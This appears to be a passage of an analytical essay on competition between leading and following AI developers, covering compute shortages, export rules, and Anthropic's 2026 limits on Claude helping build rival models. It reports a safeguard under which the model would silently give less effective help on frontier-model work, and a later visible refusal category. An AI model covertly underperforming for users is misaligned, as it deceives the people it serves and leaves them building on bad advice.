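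Claude Opus 4.8 came out roughly 15 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scores 16 points higher on Epoch's index. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 15 to 30% more copies per point, one copy of the newer model is worth between 9 and 67 copies of the older one. Over the same 15 months, a 13-fold yearly fall in price makes the older level of capability about 25 times cheaper. For the same money, the follower could therefore get almost three times as much research from extra copies at the older level as from the newer model, or less than half as much. This calculation treats the models as interchangeable, which they aren't when the newer one can do something the older one can't do at all.

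Epoch's estimate is a limited guide to research because it covers five tests in mathematics, science and games, which computers can mark, and leaves out the cost of checking open-ended work. Some of the early fall in prices may also come from companies dropping the premium they charge for a new capability, so the compute needed may fall more slowly than prices.

Epoch's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the AI chips that manufacturers can build from 2025 to 2027. With the most capable models, agents working around the clock would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, they would supply the hours of 8 billion employees, 11 to 57 times as many. DeepSeek V4 Pro came last in the test of seven models on 36 research tasks, so many of those hours would produce worse work.

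Falling prices don't meet Epoch's test of asymmetry, though, because the leader can also buy 13 times as many copies of last year's capability, and it still has ten times the follower's budget. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, partly because the leaders' own models also keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance. A follower gains more than the leader only if extra labour is worth less to the leader, for instance because the leader already has more ideas than it can test, as Anthropic says its staff do.

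Labour is also becoming more plentiful relative to the compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If labour and experiments are complements, this trend makes compute for experiments more valuable each year and leaves a follower without it worse off.

### Moonshot's chips abroad

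Moonshot has tried to deal with its shortage by using chips outside China. Kratsios accused it of accessing Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, in breach of American export rules, and said it had probably used them to train its models. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the company was looking for more chips of the same generation to build a successor much larger than Kimi K3.

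That became harder on 19 November, when the United States began requiring licences for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it expects to need a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. The new rule could also delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 into 2027.

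Moonshot has its own models and can download any open-weight model, so it would still have plenty of AI labour after losing those chips. It still expects to take twice as long without them, which suggests that AI labour can't easily replace the missing compute. We can't tell from this which of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is more accurate, because we don't know what share of Moonshot's chips is abroad, and because a larger model takes longer to train on fewer chips however good the research is.

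The tenfold shortage may grow. Since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch also estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a follower with a tenth of Anthropic's compute only doubled its own spending each year, then at equal prices it would have a twentieth of Anthropic's compute after one year and a fortieth after two. A fivefold saving from distillation would reduce the initial tenfold shortage to twofold, but would reduce the shortage after two years only to eightfold.

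## Anthropic's limits on using Claude to build rival models

A follower that rents the leader's model depends on the leader to keep selling access and to let the model help with the follower's research. In June 2026 Anthropic limited what its newest model would do for people building other large language models. It softened the policy a day later, after an outcry, but kept the limit.

### From a silent limit to a visible one

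On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, is the same model with fewer safeguards. Fable's system card, a 319-page report on its safety tests and abilities, described a safeguard that the launch announcement had left out. If Fable detected a request for help developing frontier language models, it would give less effective help without telling the user. Anthropic's examples of such work were pretraining pipelines (the systems for the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for spreading training across many chips, and AI chip design. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, drew attention to the passage the day after the release.

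Fable had visible safeguards for hacking, biology and distillation, which passed flagged requests to a weaker model and told the user. For work on frontier models, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or slightly adjusting its weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It expected the model to behave much as usual otherwise, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

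Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives safety as the main reason for the safeguard. The company worried about speeding up AI development in general, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. In particular, it didn't want to help other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but such terms mostly restrain people who intend to follow them, and Anthropic wanted to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

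*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected some of the reactions to the limits. Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for research in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, expected the limits to hold back medical research that involves AI. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while promising to sabotage everyone else's.

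Andrew Ng, formerly of Google Brain, objected to the policy on commercial grounds, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding people to use its tools to write competing software. He also pointed out that Anthropic had benefited from open research such as Google's paper on the transformer.

Some of these people objected mainly to the secrecy and others to the limit itself, and Anthropic gave way only on the secrecy. On 10 June it apologised ("We made the wrong tradeoff") and promised that Fable would visibly pass flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Customers who connect their own software to Claude would get a refusal with a reason. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would still downgrade some requests, partly because of its terms of service. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

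Anthropic said the visible version has to cover a broader range of requests, so it wrongly flags more of them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*. But a researcher who sees the notice at least knows to check the answer or use something else. With the silent version, a team could have spent weeks building on bad advice, and people whose work Fable had never flagged would also have had reason to doubt its answers.

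On 12 June, two days after the reversal, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals, according to IDC's *Anthropic, Trump, and Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had extracted restricted information about cyberattacks from the model, and Amazon's chief executive had warned the government. Anthropic responded by switching Fable off for all its customers, and restored access after the government lifted the restrictions. While the order lasted, it restricted followers far more than a filter on 0.03% of traffic could.

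### Whether the limit still applies

Anthropic kept the limit for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. In October 2026, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* still listed "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among the requests that either model might pass to an Opus model. Anthropic had changed the examples slightly, removing pretraining pipelines and adding kernels (low-level programs) for "certain non-standard chips".

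It is less clear whether the limit covers Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology but doesn't list one for AI development alongside them. That isn't good evidence that the limit has gone, because Fable 5.1 had the limit and the introduction to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) also names only those two fields. In late November, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, still included a refusal category for work that could help develop competing models. The guide covers Fable 5.1 and several smaller models but doesn't mention Fable 5.2 or state which categories apply to which model.

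The same guide suggests that the filter has become more accurate. Anthropic now charges customers for refused requests in this category even if Claude has produced no output, and it charges for such refusals only in categories where it measures few false alarms.

OpenAI's and Google's terms also prohibit using their services to build competing models, but neither company appears to have a filter aimed at this work. OpenAI did initially restrict GPT-5.6 by customer rather than by topic. According to the law firm Steptoe, only organisations on an unpublished list could use it, and nobody could apply to join. The government was responsible for this arrangement, and OpenAI said it shouldn't become the long-term default.

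### What a follower loses

As written, the terms of service are stricter than the filter. They forbid using any Claude model to build a competitor, while the filter passes the request to Opus 4.8, which may well fulfill it. A company that obeys the terms therefore loses little from the filter. The filter affects companies that ignore the terms, and people who aren't competing with Anthropic but whose work resembles a competitor's, such as academics who train open models.

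The loss also depends on how much of the follower's work the filter catches, and we can infer little about that from the 0.03% figure. The filter would catch about 3% of the affected organisations' requests if they produced 1% of Claude's traffic, but 30% if they produced only 0.1%. Anthropic made the 0.03% estimate for the silent version of the filter, so the visible version probably catches more.

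Suppose a follower's project takes 100 days with Opus 4.8. Restricted work takes 20 of them, other work that AI can help with takes 50, and waiting for chips takes 30. If Fable does all the AI-assisted work 1.5 times as fast as Opus, the project takes:

| What the follower uses | Days |
|---|---|
| Fable for everything | 77 |
| Opus 4.8 for restricted work, Fable for the rest | 83 |
| Opus 4.8 for everything | 100 |

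The filter makes the project 9% longer, while withholding Fable entirely would make it 30% longer. The filter delays the project more if Fable is especially good at the restricted work. If Fable did that work three times as fast as Opus, an unrestricted project would take 70 days, and the filter would make it 19% longer.

Anthropic's head of product management told Goldman that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 or other frontier models. The Remote Labor Index tests models on projects typical of paid remote work. Fable completed 16.1% of these projects to a professional standard, about twice as many as Opus, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

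Neither comparison is about building language models. PostTrainBench is closer to that work, and Opus 4.8 did slightly better on it than Fable 5, though Fable's safeguards may have lowered its score. Even that test is very different from running a training job on tens of thousands of chips.

A follower can also go to another company. By November it had several good alternatives, as the scores (in %) in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* show:

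| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 32.4 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 42.8 | 41.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 56.3 | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 52.6 | 74.6 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 64.8 |
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9 | 41.3 | 21.3 | 20.8 | – |

Fable 5.1 came out at the beginning of September. Within ten weeks, models from OpenAI and Google had beaten it on all three programming and science tests, as had Anthropic's own cheaper Opus 5.5. A limit on Fable 5.1 therefore can't have held a follower back for long, at least on work like this. Fable 5.2 then moved ahead again. If Anthropic limits each new Fable in the same way, followers will always have to wait for an equal model from someone else, but the wait may be only weeks. The programming scores aren't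 a reliable guide on their own, though, since Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index as either GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5.

The limit on kernels restricts work that matters a great deal to Chinese followers. If "non-standard chips" includes Chinese accelerators, the limit covers much of the work Zhipu did to triple the speed of GLM-5.3-Flash. Zhipu did this without Fable, although Fable might have saved it some time.

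### What the restriction is evidence of

The safeguard may be evidence that access to the best model matters, but it isn't proof. Anthropic sees how its own researchers use each new model and has productivity data that outsiders don't. It kept the limit despite a public quarrel with its customers, even when it apologised. The critics evidently thought Fable was valuable too, since Lambert would have had little reason to complain about losing a model that was no better than the previous one.

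But the limit cost Anthropic very little revenue, since it blocked only 0.03% of traffic, and the company doesn't seem to have expected the reaction to the secrecy. Even a small chance of slowing down a rival may be enough to justify a restriction that costs almost nothing. Whatever the strength of its safety concerns, Anthropic also had an obvious commercial motive, and it had confidentially filed to go public about a week before the release. Companies write bans on building competing products into their terms without first measuring how much their own product would help.

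Anthropic's system card reports no sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress due to AI, and finds that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's limits, since a model could make a rival 20% faster without doubling its pace or replacing its researchers. But if AI as a whole gave a 20% speed-up, the step from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 would contribute even less.

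The evidence behind Anthropic's beliefs was also weak. Anthropic cites its February 2026 risk report in explaining the safeguard. A month before Fable's release, METR (2026) reviewed that report's section on automated research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusions. METR judged that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it, so Anthropic may have been underestimating the effect.

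METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed makes Anthropic's worry more reasonable, but it doesn't measure what a follower loses by using Opus 4.8 instead of Anthropic's newest model for infrastructure work. Measuring that would require giving similar engineers the same restricted tasks with each model. The safeguard itself shows little about the size of the loss, though it is good evidence that Anthropic believed access to its newest model could matter to rivals.

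### Keeping the model at home

A developer can hold followers back much more by not releasing the model. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, when the company surveyed them about it. Anthropic considered models of that class too dangerous for general release, mostly because they were so good at finding weaknesses in software, so it gave access only to selected partners. The public got a model of that class on 9 June. Everyone else therefore waited at least ten weeks, unless they could get an equal model elsewhere.

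This was close to the three-month delay in the worked example, which removed most of the benefit of using the leader's models. The leader in that example accelerates far faster than any real company, but the comparison suggests that Anthropic's slow release did more than the safeguard to keep its research advantage. The slow release also affected all research, while the safeguard covers only a few kinds.

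A developer that keeps its best models secret loses sales. Anthropic could give up 0.03% of its traffic indefinitely, but it could hardly do without the revenue from its best models.

### Howard's opposite rule

Howard proposed the reverse of Anthropic's policy, in posts that Willison reproduces. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier then wouldn't advance "by definition" and that power would be less concentrated. (Howard doesn't actually want to slow down self-improving AI. The argument was that a company which does want to should start with itself.)

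The rule would narrow the gap, but the frontier would still advance. The leader could continue its research with people and other models, and followers would be using the best model in the world to build a better one. If a follower got ahead, it would become the company that has to abstain.

We can put this into the two-developer model by letting the leader use only the follower's best model for research, while the follower uses the leader's at once. The equations become dL/dt = s(F) and dF/dt = s(L). With the same starting positions and the same s as before, the results after a year are:

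| Rule | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the leader's models | 20.5 | 15.3 | 5.2 |
| Leader uses only the follower's models | 14.4 | 12.3 | 2.1 |

The leader makes much less progress, and the gap shrinks by more than half. But the follower makes less progress too, because the models it borrows improve more slowly. With equal staff and compute, the follower keeps getting closer but doesn't overtake the leader. A follower with better researchers or more chips could pass the leader.

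The rule would be hard to enforce. Somebody would have to know which company has the best model, and a company can hide a strong model by not releasing it. The leader would also have to sell its rivals a research tool that it can't use itself, which would give companies a reason to avoid taking the lead, or at least to hide it.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced a weaker form of abstention in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He also announced that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment.

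These steps affect followers in opposite ways, and the announcement as a whole could easily leave them waiting longer than before. Suppose Anthropic would normally release a model 30 days after its researchers started using it. If the release date stays the same, the 14-day wait shortens the access delay to 16 days. But if the pause then postpones the release by 60 days, the delay becomes 76 days.

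The 14-day wait also slows Anthropic very little. If a new model makes research 10% faster than the previous one, Anthropic loses a little over one day's progress by using the old model for another two weeks. It would lose much more if new models made research several times as fast.

Delaying pretraining doesn't change the access delay, because Anthropic's researchers and customers both get the model later. But it can reduce Anthropic's lead if rivals keep working at full speed. A follower won't necessarily gain six weeks, since Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and may train a better model when it starts.

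In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate doesn't cover how far rivals would catch up, which a pause at one company can affect more, especially if the companies are close in capability.

| Measure | Effect on followers' access delay | Effect on the leader's research |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on building frontier models | Longer for restricted work | None |
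| Keeping models internal | Longer for all work | None directly |
| Howard's rule | None left, and followers get the model first | Slower |
| 14-day wait before capabilities research | Up to 14 days shorter | Slightly slower |
| Pause in general release | Longer by the length of the pause | None directly |
| Delay in pretraining | Unchanged | Slower for a while |

### Open weights depend on their developers

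Followers can avoid all these restrictions by downloading an open-weight model, but only if somebody publishes a good one. A developer can keep its next model to itself, release it later than before, or attach a licence that forbids commercial use, as FrontisAI did. A follower that relied entirely on open-weight models would then be stuck with its present speed-up, which is the worst position in the worked example.

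A developer can also release the weights of its small models while keeping its best ones closed. On 10 June, during the argument over Fable, Google released DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, but its strongest Gemini models remain closed. A small open model can be very useful to people who want to retrain one, as the rebuilds of AlphaEvolve showed, but it can't replace the leader's best model on work that needs a model that strong.

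Ng thought the events of June would lead companies and governments to invest more in open alternatives, because they had seen how suddenly Anthropic or Washington could cut them off. If so, restrictions on closed models could increase the supply of open ones. But the strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies that are followers. Publishing its models helps a follower win users and outside support, and it gives away little that the leader doesn't already have. If Moonshot or Zhipu took the lead, it would have the same reasons as Anthropic to keep its best model from its rivals.
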